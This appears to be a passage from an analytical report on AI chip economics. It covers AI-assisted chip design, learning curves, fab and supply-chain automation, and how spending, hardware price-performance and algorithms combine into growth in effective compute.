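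Factories have made these TPUs and they work, so AlphaChip's layouts are good enough for a commercial chip. That doesn't show they are better than what other software would have produced. The public test results support the critics, although AlphaChip may do better on Google's own designs, which resemble the ones it trained on. The outcome hardly matters for the price of computing, because the best and worst layouts in the table differ by only 3% in power and 1.5% in the area of their small cells.

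### Circuits that AI has improved

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system announced in 2025, works on code instead of layouts. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains the method. A programmer supplies a working program, instructions and an automatic test that scores new versions. Language models propose changes, and the best correct versions become starting points for further changes.

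Google DeepMind applied its language-model system AlphaEvolve to the Verilog code of an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming TPU. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits, and Google's engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked. But Google DeepMind acknowledged that ordinary synthesis software had independently found the same saving. The result shows that a language model can safely edit a highly optimised circuit, but it isn't evidence that doing so makes the chip cheaper.

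Whenever Nvidia adopts a new manufacturing process, it has to redraw 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells, the small building blocks from which software assembles a chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*, Nvidia says this used to take eight engineers about ten months, and a reinforcement learning program now does it overnight on one GPU. The comparison leaves out the work of building the program.

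*How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* describes a program called NVCell. One part proposes layouts for a cell, and another learns to correct violations of the factory's rules, such as wires that are too close together. The finished cells match or beat human designs in area, power and speed.

A second Nvidia program, PrefixRL, designs arithmetic circuits. Its 64-bit adder takes up 25% less area than one from standard design software, but an adder is a small part of a chip. If arithmetic circuits filled a tenth of a chip, making all of them 25% smaller would shrink the chip by 2.5%.

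Nvidia also trained language models on its internal documents and on the code of every GPU it has designed. It uses them to answer junior engineers' questions, write short pieces of code and summarise bug reports. All these results come from Nvidia itself. They cover single tasks and circuits, so they don't show how much better or cheaper a finished GPU became. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the March 2026 conference that verification was still the slowest stage and that AI was a long way from designing a GPU without people.

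### Agents that go from specification to layout

Language-model agents can attempt the steps that reinforcement learning left to engineers, because they can write logic, tests and settings for other software. *ASIC-Agent* (2025) describes a system in which one agent coordinates the work and others use existing design software to carry out particular steps. The layout agent writes the settings for an open-source placement and routing program, monitors the run and tries again if the result misses its targets.

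The start-up Verkor went further with a system called Design Conductor. It gave the system a 219-word list of requirements for a simple processor, a reference simulator and technical manuals. The system produced several complete layouts in 12 hours without human help. Krishna and colleagues, who work for Verkor, report a clock speed of 1.48 gigahertz, slightly below the target of 1.6. They compare the processor's score on a standard test to that of a low-end Intel laptop chip from 2011.

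The system found its mistakes by running test programs on both its design and the reference simulator and comparing every step. In one case the processor jumped to a new place in a program but still carried out an instruction it should have skipped. The agent traced the fault to the circuit that discards such instructions. This method works well for processors because a trusted simulator already exists, but for a new kind of AI chip somebody would have to write one first.

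No factory has made Verkor's processor. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* notes that the company tested it only in simulation, and the layout uses an academic model of a 7nm process. Without its cache memory, the processor covers only 0.0028 square millimetres, so almost 300,000 of them would fit on an 800-square-millimetre AI die. An AI chip is less complex than its size suggests because it repeats the same units many times, but it is still far more complex than Verkor's processor.

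Krishna and colleagues report that the system sometimes treated Verilog as if it were ordinary software, which runs line by line, and once wrongly predicted that fewer lines of code would make a circuit faster. It also needed very exact instructions. When the requirements did not limit the average number of clock cycles per instruction, it sometimes produced a much slower processor. The company concluded that experienced architects would still have to guide the system.

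Two months later Verkor published a second version that used newer language models. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes four designs. The largest, VerTQ, is an accelerator for running language models and has 5,129 arithmetic units. It uses TurboQuant, a method Google had publicised in March 2026, to compress the data a model keeps about text it has already processed. The agents chose the architecture themselves, wrote and tested the logic, and produced a layout in 80 hours.

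The layout was for an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip, at 125 megahertz. Verkor estimates that VerTQ would take up 5.7 square millimetres on a 16nm process. Verkor simulated the accelerator with a small language model, but its servers could handle only 64 tokens of text, not the 32,000 it considers a more thorough test. It had also told the agents to leave out all error handling, which a commercial chip would need.

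The agents also built a circuit for adding 32-bit numbers that reached 896 megahertz on an FPGA. Verkor says this is faster than the equivalent circuit in the FPGA maker's library, though it uses slightly more logic. For this design, the agents spent most of their effort writing and running 918,000 tests.

The second version still sometimes rewrote the logic when changing the settings would have solved the problem. Verkor found that human review had become the main bottleneck. This is likely to be a bigger problem on a large chip, where a missed fault can mean paying for new masks.

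Some chip designs by AI agents have run on real hardware, though only on FPGAs. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes a project in which agents changed and tested a simple processor while a person set the goals, suggested directions and approved the work. It reports 115 simulations, 40 FPGA layouts and four runs on a physical board. Running a design on a board can expose logic faults that simulation missed, but an FPGA has its own wiring and circuits, so the test can't show whether a custom chip with the same logic would reach its planned speed.

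Established suppliers are also adding agents to their products. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) lists releases by Cadence and Siemens from February 2026, along with new tests of how well agents repair faults in real hardware code. Most chip companies already use these suppliers' software, so agents could spread quickly if they prove reliable.

### What design adds to the price of a chip

Krishna and colleagues put the cost of designing an advanced chip at more than $400 million and a set of masks for the N2 process at more than $30 million. They give no source for either figure, and a company that sells automated design benefits if people think design is expensive. If the figures are right, the cost per chip depends on how many the company makes:

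*design cost per chip = (design + masks) ÷ number of chips made*

| Chips made | Design and masks, per chip | Share of a $30,000 price | Cost per chip if design becomes 90% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $43,000 | 143% | $7,000 |
| 100,000 | $4,300 | 14% | $700 |
| 1,000,000 | $430 | 1.4% | $70 |
| 5,000,000 | $86 | 0.3% | $14 |

The leading AI chips belong in the lower half of the table, because a single one-gigawatt data centre holds roughly half a million of them at 1.8 kilowatts per chip, the figure from the opening example. If a million are sold, cutting the cost of design by 90% would save $360 per chip, or 1.2% of the price, and the saving would happen only once. The opening example's design cost of $2,000 per chip corresponds, on these figures, to a less successful product that sells about 200,000 units.

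Large savings in labour can have little effect on price, as with Nvidia's standard cells. Eight engineers working for ten months at $25,000 each per month would cost $2 million, which is half a percent of the cost of a $400 million design, or $2 per chip if a million are made. The time saved may be worth more than the $2 million, because engineers can't finish a layout until the cells for the new process are ready.

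### Better designs, faster cycles and special-purpose chips

For the buyer of a mass-produced chip, a slightly better design is worth more than a design that costs nothing to produce. If a new layout or circuit made the $40,000 system from the opening example 5% faster at the same cost and power, the buyer would get extra work worth $2,000, valued at the old cost per operation. Eliminating all design and mask costs would save $430 per unit at a volume of a million.

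But this would be a one-off gain unless the design software delivered another 5% in every new generation. Layout offers limited scope for this, since rearranging a given set of blocks can shorten the wires between them only so far. The trials so far have shown one-time gains, while performance per dollar of AI chips has been growing by 40–50% a year.

Shorter design cycles could affect the yearly rate more. Krishna and colleagues predict that teams with agents will complete the most complex chips in three to six months instead of 18 to 36. If each new design improves a chip by 10% on the same manufacturing process, one design every two years gives growth of about 5% a year, and one every six months gives 21%. Masks for four designs in two years would cost at least $120 million at N2 prices, which a company selling millions of chips could easily afford.

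That calculation assumes that engineers or agents have a new 10% improvement ready every six months. If they are working through a fixed stock of ideas, faster cycles only use it up sooner. A more certain benefit of shorter cycles is that architects could better predict which AI models customers will run when a chip is finished, because they would have to look only six months ahead instead of two years.

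Ricursive Intelligence aims to speed up chip design. It raised $300 million in January 2026 at a $4 billion valuation. At the time, it had no commercial chip or public test results, according to CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips*. In November it released a language model called Ripple-65B. DonanımHaber's *Google'ın eski çip mimarları, sıfırdan çip tasarlayabilen yapay zekâ geliştirdi* reports that the model did well on a software-writing test. The scores come from the company and don't measure how well the model designs chips.

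Ricursive's platform also covers only part of the process. According to Elektroniktidningen, it handles synthesis, placement, routing and the final checks, after the architecture, logic and verification are finished. If those later steps took 40% of an 18-month project, finishing them instantly would still leave nearly 11 months of work. The company's long-term aim is the chip technology loop described in the previous section.

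Goldie makes a different argument for speed, according to Infobae. Companies can afford to make only a few kinds of chip when each takes a year or two to design. If design took a week, they could make custom chips for many more uses. The same reasoning applies to a chip built for a single AI model. Suppose a custom chip saves its owner $5,000 compared with a general-purpose one. If design and masks cost $430 million, the owner needs 86,000 chips to break even. If design became 90% cheaper, the owner would need 14,000.

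Verkor published the VerTQ design about six weeks after Google publicised TurboQuant, which suggests how quickly a design for such a chip might follow a new algorithm. A manufactured version would take longer, since a factory would have to make the masks, process the wafers and test the chips. The chip's cost per year would also depend on how long its owner kept using the algorithm. A $10,000 chip that becomes useless after one year costs as much per year as a $50,000 chip that lasts five.

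Most of these trials don't change how chips are manufactured. NVCell helps designers move to a new process sooner, but it doesn't make the wafers cheaper. If automated design made both processor dies in Nvidia's B200 10% smaller, more of them would fit on each wafer and a smaller share would have defects. At the yields used earlier, that would save about $130 per B200, or 2% of its production cost, and the memory would cost the same.

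## Cheaper production at a fixed transistor size

Automated design leaves most of manufacturing unchanged, but production could still get cheaper if transistors stopped shrinking at N2. Owners could run their machines for longer and spread research and design costs over longer product lives. Manufacturers could learn from experience, and robots could replace workers in fabs and in the industries that supply them. Longer use would cut some costs by a third to a half, but only once. Learning would bring further gains for as long as production grew, though at a rate well below the recent 49% a year. Automating the whole supply chain might cut costs more, but nobody has tried it.

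### Machines that outlast their depreciation

Firms deduct the price of a machine from their income over several years, which is called depreciation. By Bajarin's figures, machines and buildings add $9,300–10,000 to the cost of each N2 wafer over five years of full production. If they were used for fifteen years, they would add $3,100–3,300. By the earlier estimate, an N2 wafer costs TSMC about $19,200, so longer use would make it about a third cheaper to produce, not counting any extra repairs.

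A leading fab rarely does leading-edge work for fifteen years, because its best customers move to the next node. If there were no next node, they would have no reason to leave.

Chips cost less to make once a fab's equipment has been written off, but their prices won't necessarily fall. *Economics after Moore's Law*, a post on the Soft Machines blog, argues that most of a chip's cost is the cost of capital, and that further chips cost little to make once the owner has written that off. It therefore predicted that prices of older microprocessors would "fall precipitously". A written-off N2 fab could produce wafers for about $9,600, half the full cost. But if customers want more wafers than the old fabs can supply, somebody has to build a new fab, and will do so only if the price of wafers covers the new machines. The owners of old fabs can then charge that price too. This may be why foundries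 considered raising prices in 2026 for 28nm wafers, among others, even though these mostly come from paid-off equipment.

### Longer product lives

In 2021 Lennart Heim, who studies computing and AI policy, argued in *Transformative AI and Compute* that hardware "will first get better and then get cheaper". His argument is that when engineers run out of improvements, designs settle down and the industry can concentrate on making them cheaply. He drew on a rough forecast by Ajeya Cotra, in which price-performance could rise 144-fold in about twenty years. Better transistors would contribute a factor of 3 and chip designs suited to AI a factor of 6. The other eightfold gain consists of three factors of 2:

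- Chip companies spread their research costs over longer periods.
- Owners keep their chips for longer.
- Larger and more specialised production lowers manufacturing costs.

An eightfold gain over twenty years is 11% a year. Cotra called her hardware estimates "unusually unstable" and expected that talking to an expert could change her mind.

The factor of 2 for keeping chips longer looks plausible, because in Epoch AI's data-centre model the yearly cost nearly halves if chips last seven years instead of three.

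The estimates in the previous section give less support to the factor for research. They put design and masks at $430 per chip if the company sells a million, so selling two million would save $215 on a chip that sells for $30,000. Foundries and machine makers also recover research costs through their prices, but much of the gap between the B200's $6,400 production cost and its selling price is Nvidia's margin. That margin would have to shrink for buyers to pay half as much.

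Slower progress doesn't guarantee this, because buyers benefit only if rivals force the price down. A company has already spent its research money by the time it sets a price, so it charges what customers will pay. They might even pay more for a chip that stays useful for ten years than for one that is out of date after four.

The blog post *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* expects that to happen. It estimates that nearly any country could make chips with technology about ten years old, because trade secrets have spread and manufacturers can buy the equipment and hire people who know it. If the best chips stopped improving, competitors would catch up in about a decade. If chips then sold for twice their production cost, B200 buyers would get two to three times as much for their money, more than Cotra's factor.

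The ten-year figure is a guess, and judging by history, access to know-how seems to matter as much as time. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. They say China has struggled to reach the frontier with policies similar to Taiwan's and South Korea's because it has had less access to that technology.

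### Learning curves

Workers and engineers who make a product many times find ways to make it more cheaply. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) traces the usual formula to a 1936 study of aircraft production by Theodore Wright:

*unit cost = a × X^b*

*learning rate = 1 − 2^b*

Here *X* is the number of units made so far, *a* is the cost of the first unit, and *b* is a negative number. With a learning rate of 20%, each doubling of *X* cuts the unit cost by 20%, and *b* is −0.32.

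Suppose an AI chip costs $6,400 to produce after the first million, and the learning rate is 20%. How fast the cost falls depends on how fast production grows:

| Chips made so far | Production cost | Years needed at a constant million a year | Years needed if the total doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $6,400 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 million | $5,120 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 million | $4,096 | 3 | 2 |
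| 8 million | $3,277 | 7 | 3 |
| 16 million | $2,621 | 15 | 4 |

If output stays constant, the yearly saving from learning soon becomes small. For learning alone to raise price-performance by 49% a year, the total number of chips produced would have to grow about 3.5-fold every year. After ten years, that total would be about 240 billion chips, or about 30 for every person alive.

Goldberg and colleagues use wafer prices from 2004 to 2019 to estimate a learning rate of around 22% for foundries. In their model, a foundry's experience with a technology includes its own past output of that technology, part of its output of other technologies, and part of what foundries in other countries have produced. They find that all three matter. The estimated learning is much smaller when they leave out knowledge from other countries. Foundries don't publish their costs, so the researchers infer them from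 prices and assumptions about competition.

Manufacturers would gain experience with an unchanged process quickly at first and then slowly. World foundry capacity grew 12% a year between 2000 and 2011. If total experience grew at that rate, it would double about every six years, and at a 22% learning rate, costs would fall by 4% a year.

### How well the curves predict

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested Wright's formula and five others on 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium and transistors, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They fitted each formula to the data up to some past year, forecast the years after that and measured the error. Wright's formula gave the best forecasts, but assuming that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year did almost as well. A formula based on each year's output alone did worse over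 short periods, which suggests that experience matters as well as the size of the factory.

The errors are large over long periods. Nagy and colleagues used solar data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11, which is an expected error of about fivefold in either direction after two decades. They used the fixed-percentage formula for this forecast, but errors grew at similar rates for all the formulas.

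The two leading formulas perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. Suppose a product gets 10% cheaper every year for reasons unrelated to production, while cumulative output doubles every three years. Its price will fall about 27% with each doubling, which will appear as a 27% learning rate even though production didn't cause the decline. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) adds that swings in yearly output don't help much to distinguish declines caused by production from those that aren't, because cumulative output smooths the swings out.

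The Second World War offers a better test, since governments ordered weapons because they needed them, not because prices had fallen. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, found that production experience and outside technical progress contributed roughly equally to the fall in costs. For chips, much of the outside progress came from shrinking transistors, so a learning rate taken from a simple plot of chip costs against output would overstate how much production experience will lower costs once shrinking stops. Goldberg and colleagues partly avoid this problem by estimating separate effects for each technology and each quarter.

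*The structure of technological learning* (2026) gives nuclear reactors as an example of a product that has become more expensive with experience. AI chips are more likely than reactors to follow a learning curve, because fabs make them by the million. The fabs themselves look more like reactors, because each takes years to build and their cost per unit of capacity has risen from node to node.

Learning also depends on whether experience from making one version of a product carries over to others. If automated design led every AI company to order its own chip, each design would have a shorter production run. The foundry would still learn from all of them, because it would make them on the same machines.

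### Wafers on an old node

Records from nodes older than 28nm give an idea of how wafer prices change after a node's introduction. In *Quality-Adjusted Price Measurement* (2017), Byrne, Kovak and Michaels analysed more than 6,000 foundry orders from 2004 to 2010, on nodes down to 45nm. The average wafer price fell from $1,321 to $1,126, although customers were moving to larger wafers and finer lines, which cost more.

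Their estimates of what each feature adds to the price imply that the move to more advanced wafers would by itself have raised the average price by about a third. As a rough estimate, the price of an unchanged wafer must therefore have fallen by about 36% in six years, or 7% a year.

Better yields probably explain little of this, because foundries at the time used processes at least a generation old and had already removed most of the defects. Competition explains some of it. Chinese foundries typically adopted a technology at least two years after Taiwanese ones and charged on average 17% less for wafers with the same specifications. The price gap on each technology narrowed to about 10% in the following years. China's share of world foundry capacity rose from 7% in 2000 to 22% in 2011.

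If 28nm wafers had also become 7% cheaper every year from their reported $3,000 in 2014, they would have cost about $1,250 in 2026. Price rises in 2026 make such a steep fall doubtful. Even if prices fell 7% a year, a buyer would get only 8% more transistors per dollar each year, far less than when shrinking made each transistor 20–30% cheaper. N2 wafer prices might also fall more slowly, because far fewer companies can make N2 wafers than could make 180nm wafers in 2004.

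### Flash memory

In the 2010s, makers of flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, largely stopped shrinking its storage cells and began stacking them in layers. They deposit dozens of layers of material and then etch holes through the whole stack at once, so one patterning step serves many layers of cells.

An invented example shows why this lowers the cost of storage, and why the gains diminish. Suppose a wafer costs $2,000 before it has any cells, and each layer of cells adds $20:

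| Layers | Cost of wafer | Cost per layer of cells | Saving from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | $2,640 | $83 | – |
| 64 | $3,280 | $51 | 38% |
| 128 | $4,560 | $36 | 30% |
| 256 | $7,120 | $28 | 22% |

The cost per layer can't fall below $20, however many layers the maker adds. In practice, taller stacks are also harder to etch and more likely to contain defects.

Flash memory shows that chipmakers can keep lowering costs without shrinking features, but its method suits a simple cell repeated billions of times. Processors have varied circuits and run hot, and stacking finished processor dies still requires putting each die through the expensive steps separately. Makers of high-bandwidth memory also stack finished dies, so they have the same problem. According to *Semiconductors will see an end of history*, each extra layer costs more than the one before because errors accumulate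 and assembly takes longer. A flash-like method for ordinary memory would matter more to AI than one for processors, since memory is the largest component cost.

### Solar panels

Solar cells are also made of silicon, and they became cheaper without shrinking. *Charge Carrier Dynamics of Methylammonium Lead-Iodide Perovskite Solar Cells* (2016) reports that panels cost 25 euros per watt in 1980 and less than 0.50 in 2014, a fiftyfold fall, or about 11% a year. It also reports a learning rate of about 20%, meaning that the price fell by that much with each doubling of cumulative production. At that rate, a fiftyfold fall would take more than 17 doublings. Nagy and colleagues estimate that solar production doubled roughly every three years, which gives only about 11 doublings over the period and implies a learning rate nearer 30%. The learning rate is therefore less certain than the fall in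 price.

Several improvements lowered the cost of solar power. According to *Revisiting Thin Silicon for Photovoltaics* (2019), the share of sunlight that standard panels turned into electricity rose from 14% in 2010 to 19% in 2018, so the same area of panel produced 36% more power. A new cell design cost less to make than the one it replaced. Factories also became cheaper to build for a given output, and thinner wafers offered further savings by using less silicon.

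This record is encouraging for AI hardware because it shows that many small improvements can add up to a large one over decades. But solar makers could use simpler machines as they learned, because a solar cell is a single large device with coarse features. An N2 chip needs many patterning steps that must line up to within a few nanometres, and chip makers working at a fixed size would still need most of those steps.

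Solar also shows that as one component gets cheaper, other costs make up more of the total. By 2014 the panel accounted for less than half of a system's cost, so halving its price again would have cut the total by less than a quarter. The rest includes mounting, wiring and installation. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) finds that these costs also fall with experience, and that each country's costs depend strongly on what happens in others. Since installation offered limited savings, more efficient panels became the best way to lower the total cost. Similarly, a faster chip makes better use of an expensive data centre, but this saving would disappear if chips got cheaper without getting better.

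### Why old chips are not already the cheapest

AI companies queue for the newest chips, even though one might expect ten-year-old chips to offer the most computing per dollar because mature technology gets so cheap. The designers of the older chips have long since recovered their research costs, and some of the patents have expired.

The main reason is that old chips use much more power for the same work. In the opening section's example, electricity, cooling and the building made up $10,000 of the system's $40,000 cost, and all three grow with power use. If energy efficiency doubles every two years, a four-year-old chip needs four times as much power per operation as a new one. Even if the old chips were free, electricity, cooling and the building would cost $40,000 for the same work, as much as the entire new system.

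| Age of the free chip | Cost of the same work if efficiency doubles every 2 years | If it doubles every 5.6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $40,000 | $16,000 |
| 8 years | $160,000 | $27,000 |
| 12 years | $640,000 | $44,000 |

The last column uses the slower improvement in 16-bit efficiency between Nvidia's H100 and B300. At that rate, a free chip would remain competitive for about eleven years. This may help explain why the six-year-old A100 still had customers in 2026, although the shortage of newer chips surely mattered too. Older chips also have less memory, so a large model needs more of them, with more links between them.

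Making a new design on an old node doesn't solve the problem. TSMC's stated power savings from N16 to N2P multiply to a factor of about 7.5. If the die uses half of a system's power, building it on N16 instead of N2P would raise the example's $10,000 for electricity, cooling and the building to $42,500. The die itself costs only about $1,000, so even getting it for free wouldn't offset the extra $32,500.

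All of this is consistent with Heim's argument. Old chips are less competitive today because new ones are better, and they would stop falling behind if new ones stopped improving. But the same reasoning weakens the forecast that mature chips will become very cheap. Before Intel stopped cutting list prices on ageing chips, it cut them so that those chips could compete with newer ones, according to Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope*. Without better chips to compete with, a dominant seller would have even less reason to cut prices.

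### What automating a fab would save

The table gives a rough breakdown of the reported price of an N2 wafer. The capital cost is based on Bajarin's estimate and the profit on TSMC's historical average. The labour cost is based on an assumed 5,000 employees, at $100,000 a year each, in a fab producing 50,000 wafers a month. The energy cost is based on a generous assumption of 3,000 kilowatt-hours per wafer, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

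| Part of the price | Amount per wafer | Share of $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | $10,800 | 36% |
| Machines and buildings, over five years | $9,300–10,000 | 31–33% |
| Factory labour (assumed) | $830 | 3% |
| Energy (assumed) | $240 | 1% |
| Materials, repairs, research and overheads | $8,100–8,800 | 27–29% |

On these assumptions, removing every worker from the fab would lower the production cost by about 4%. Even if the fab employed three times as many people, removing them all would save only 13%. Robots on ceiling tracks already carry wafers between machines in modern fabs, so a lot of the remaining work is maintenance and engineering.

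The effect on the finished chip is smaller still. If labour made up 10% of the cost of making a B200, including memory and packaging, automation would save $640, or 2% of the selling price, before subtracting the cost of the robots.

Using a fab's machines better saves more money than employing fewer workers. If the machines ran 90% of the time instead of 80%, they would produce 12.5% more wafers, and the capital cost of each wafer would fall by $1,000–1,100. Raising the yield of a large die from 60% to 70% would lower its cost from about $440 to $375. An AI system that helped technicians find faults sooner could therefore save more money than robots that replaced them.

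Cheaper lithography could also reduce the capital cost. If lithography makes up a quarter of spending on machines, and machines are 80% of a fab's cost, halving the cost of lithography would save about $1,000 per N2 wafer, or 5% of the production cost. The saving would be larger if a new method also needed fewer passes. *Semiconductors will see an end of history* mentions a new company that promotes X-rays, but objects that the industry has already considered and rejected them twice. It is more hopeful about electron beams, which can draw finer patterns than light but are far too slow at present. Making fine lines in a laboratory doesn't show that a method is cheap, and comparing it with EUV would require published figures for its cost, speed and yield on complete wafers.

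### Automating the suppliers too

A fab spends little on its own workers but a great deal on machines, buildings and materials, and other people's labour went into making those. Suppose every firm in the supply chain spends 20% of its income on labour and 60% on purchases from other firms, and the remaining 20% goes to profit and to owners of land, minerals and patents. The labour in the final product is then

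*0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6² + … = 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 50%*

In this example, automating only the last firm saves 20%, while automating all of them saves 50%. The remaining 50% of the price is profit and payments to owners, which robots don't reduce. A larger fall in price would require competition to cut those too. The cost of the robots would matter less over time if other robots made them.

Costs could fall further in the long run because robots that can build chip factories can also build more robots. This is the chip production loop, which Davidson and colleagues think has about an 80% chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself. They argue that twice as many robots can build twice as much. If the extra robots also lead to any improvement in robot technology, output more than doubles, and each doubling takes less time than the last. They compare this with human population growth,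 which added both workers and people with ideas. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion.

Forethought's *The industrial explosion* describes three stages. First AI systems direct human workers, then robots replace the workers, and much later very small machines build things from the bottom up. The amount of physical labour might eventually double within days or weeks. The third stage depends on technology that nobody has built.

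If robots doubled the number of fabs while each chip still cost as much as before, the world would have more computing power, but a dollar would buy no more of it. Chips get cheaper only to the extent that robots build factories with less labour and capital and the factory owners pass on the savings. The 80% estimate is about the speed of AI progress and is not a forecast of chip prices.

### What could slow the robots down

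Davidson and colleagues directly address the objection that scarce materials would limit output. If each additional tonne of some mineral took more work to extract, doubling the number of robots would less than double output. They reply that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past, and that there is a lot of room for growth before the Earth's materials run out. This is reasonable for raw materials in general over decades, but weaker for a rapid expansion, because a shortage of one purified gas or one type of mirror could stop a fab until someone found a substitute.

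Construction takes time even if labour is free. *The industrial explosion* estimates that robot technology becomes twice as efficient only every one to four years, and that it would take years to produce millions of robots after somebody had perfected the first. Suppose robots, mines, machine makers and fabs together could build a complete copy of themselves in a certain number of years:

| Years to build a complete copy | Growth in capacity per year |
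|---|---|
| 5 | 15% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 2 | 41% |
| 1 | 100% |

TSMC already plans to expand N2 and A16 capacity by 70% a year through 2028 with human workers. It can do this because it starts from a small base and draws on suppliers that serve the whole world. To match that rate, robots would have to copy their entire supply chain in about sixteen months. They would have an advantage later, when shortages of workers or suppliers slowed the growth of human-run industries.

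The chip industry also depends on very few companies. *Economics after Moore's Law* counted four that could manufacture at the leading edge in the late 2010s, and only ASML makes EUV machines. More robots at TSMC would not help much if ASML could not supply more machines. Goldberg and colleagues note that firms can share or withhold what they know, so progress would depend on a few owners who may prefer high margins to rapid expansion. AI could weaken their position by rediscovering their methods, but that would require experiments and equipment.

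Investors may also hesitate. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that the hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre alone cost nearly $10 billion, and that the returns on much larger projects are very uncertain. Robot-built fabs would make this problem worse at first, because investors would have to pay for the robots and factories years before the fabs produced any cheap chips.

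## Spending and better algorithms as substitutes for cheaper chips

AI developers can do more even if chips don't get cheaper, either by buying more chips or by finding algorithms that need fewer operations. Both have recently added more to growth than cheaper hardware has. But spending can't keep rising at its current pace for many years, and some algorithmic gains appear only when developers also use more computing power.

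### Three growth rates multiplied

Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the operations, the same chips provide three times as much effective compute. Its yearly growth is the product of three factors:

*growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance × growth in algorithmic efficiency*

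Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta is on course to grow 1.78-fold in 2026. Performance per dollar of AI chips rose 1.49-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves vary enormously, but threefold a year is a common one. Multiplying these rates gives growth in effective compute of about eightfold a year.

Algorithms contribute 53% of the growth, spending 28% and cheaper hardware 19%, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. Cheaper hardware contributes 41% of the growth in physical computing alone, which excludes algorithms.

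If hardware improved half as fast, so that a year's gain took two years, price-performance would rise 22% a year instead of 49%.

| Scenario | Spending | Price-performance | Algorithms | Effective compute per year | Years to a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent rates | 1.78 | 1.49 | 3 | 8.0-fold | 3.3 |
| Hardware improves half as fast | 1.78 | 1.22 | 3 | 6.5-fold | 3.7 |
| Spending stops growing | 1 | 1.49 | 3 | 4.5-fold | 4.6 |
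| Both | 1 | 1.22 | 3 | 3.7-fold | 5.3 |

While spending grows this fast, slower hardware progress delays a thousandfold rise by only about four months. Once spending levels off, the slowdown matters far more for physical computing. After a decade, a fixed yearly budget would buy 54 times as much computing at the old rate of hardware progress, but only seven times as much at the new rate.

The inputs are rough because they come from different years and because capital spending also pays for buildings and, at Amazon, warehouses. The table also treats the three factors as independent, which they probably aren't.

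### Capital spending from 2025 to 2027

The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their 2026 plans at $720–740 billion. In the third quarter, they spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

They expect to spend even more in 2027. Alphabet's total will exceed $300 billion, up from about $200 billion, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*. Amazon has said only that it will spend "meaningfully more" than this year's $220 billion. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely, and LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate of $1.16 trillion for the largest data-centre operators. If both figures cover the same four companies, spending would grow by 37% or 59% respectively, well below this year's 78%.

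The companies are also running short of cash to invest. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, by Fitzgerald's count. In the third quarter, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had a combined free cash flow of −$45 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing the Financial Times. The four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their results. They and Oracle had already issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months.

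Microsoft was the exception, with a positive cash flow of $18.6 billion. It spent less than planned because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late, not because of weaker demand. The others couldn't stop spending quickly even if they wanted to. Alphabet alone has committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

A company can invest more than it earns only while it has savings or willing lenders. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39% over the year and Microsoft's 48%, about half as fast as the four companies' investment. If capital spending kept growing 78% a year, it would reach $7.3 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of current US GDP. Investment on that scale would require revenue from AI equal to a large part of what people now earn by working.

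### The case for a slowdown after 2028

In 2025 Vladimir Nesov, in *Slowdown After 2028*, used this limit to forecast when the computing used to train AI models would stop growing so quickly. He compared the largest training systems at two-year intervals and extended the trend:

| Year | Training system | 16-bit operations per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s, used for GPT-4 | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | – |
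| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | On trend | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030 | On trend | – | $770 billion |

Computing power per system grew about 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2026. Between 2024 and 2026, the cost per system grew 2.35-fold a year and price-performance only 1.42-fold, so most of the growth came from larger budgets. Nesov considered a $140 billion system barely plausible and a $770 billion one unrealistic unless AI had already become a transformative commercial success. If budgets stopped growing, computing power per system would grow only as fast as price-performance, and the 2,000-fold rise between 2022 and 2028 would take another 22 years to repeat. If hardware also improved half as fast, it would take about 45 years.

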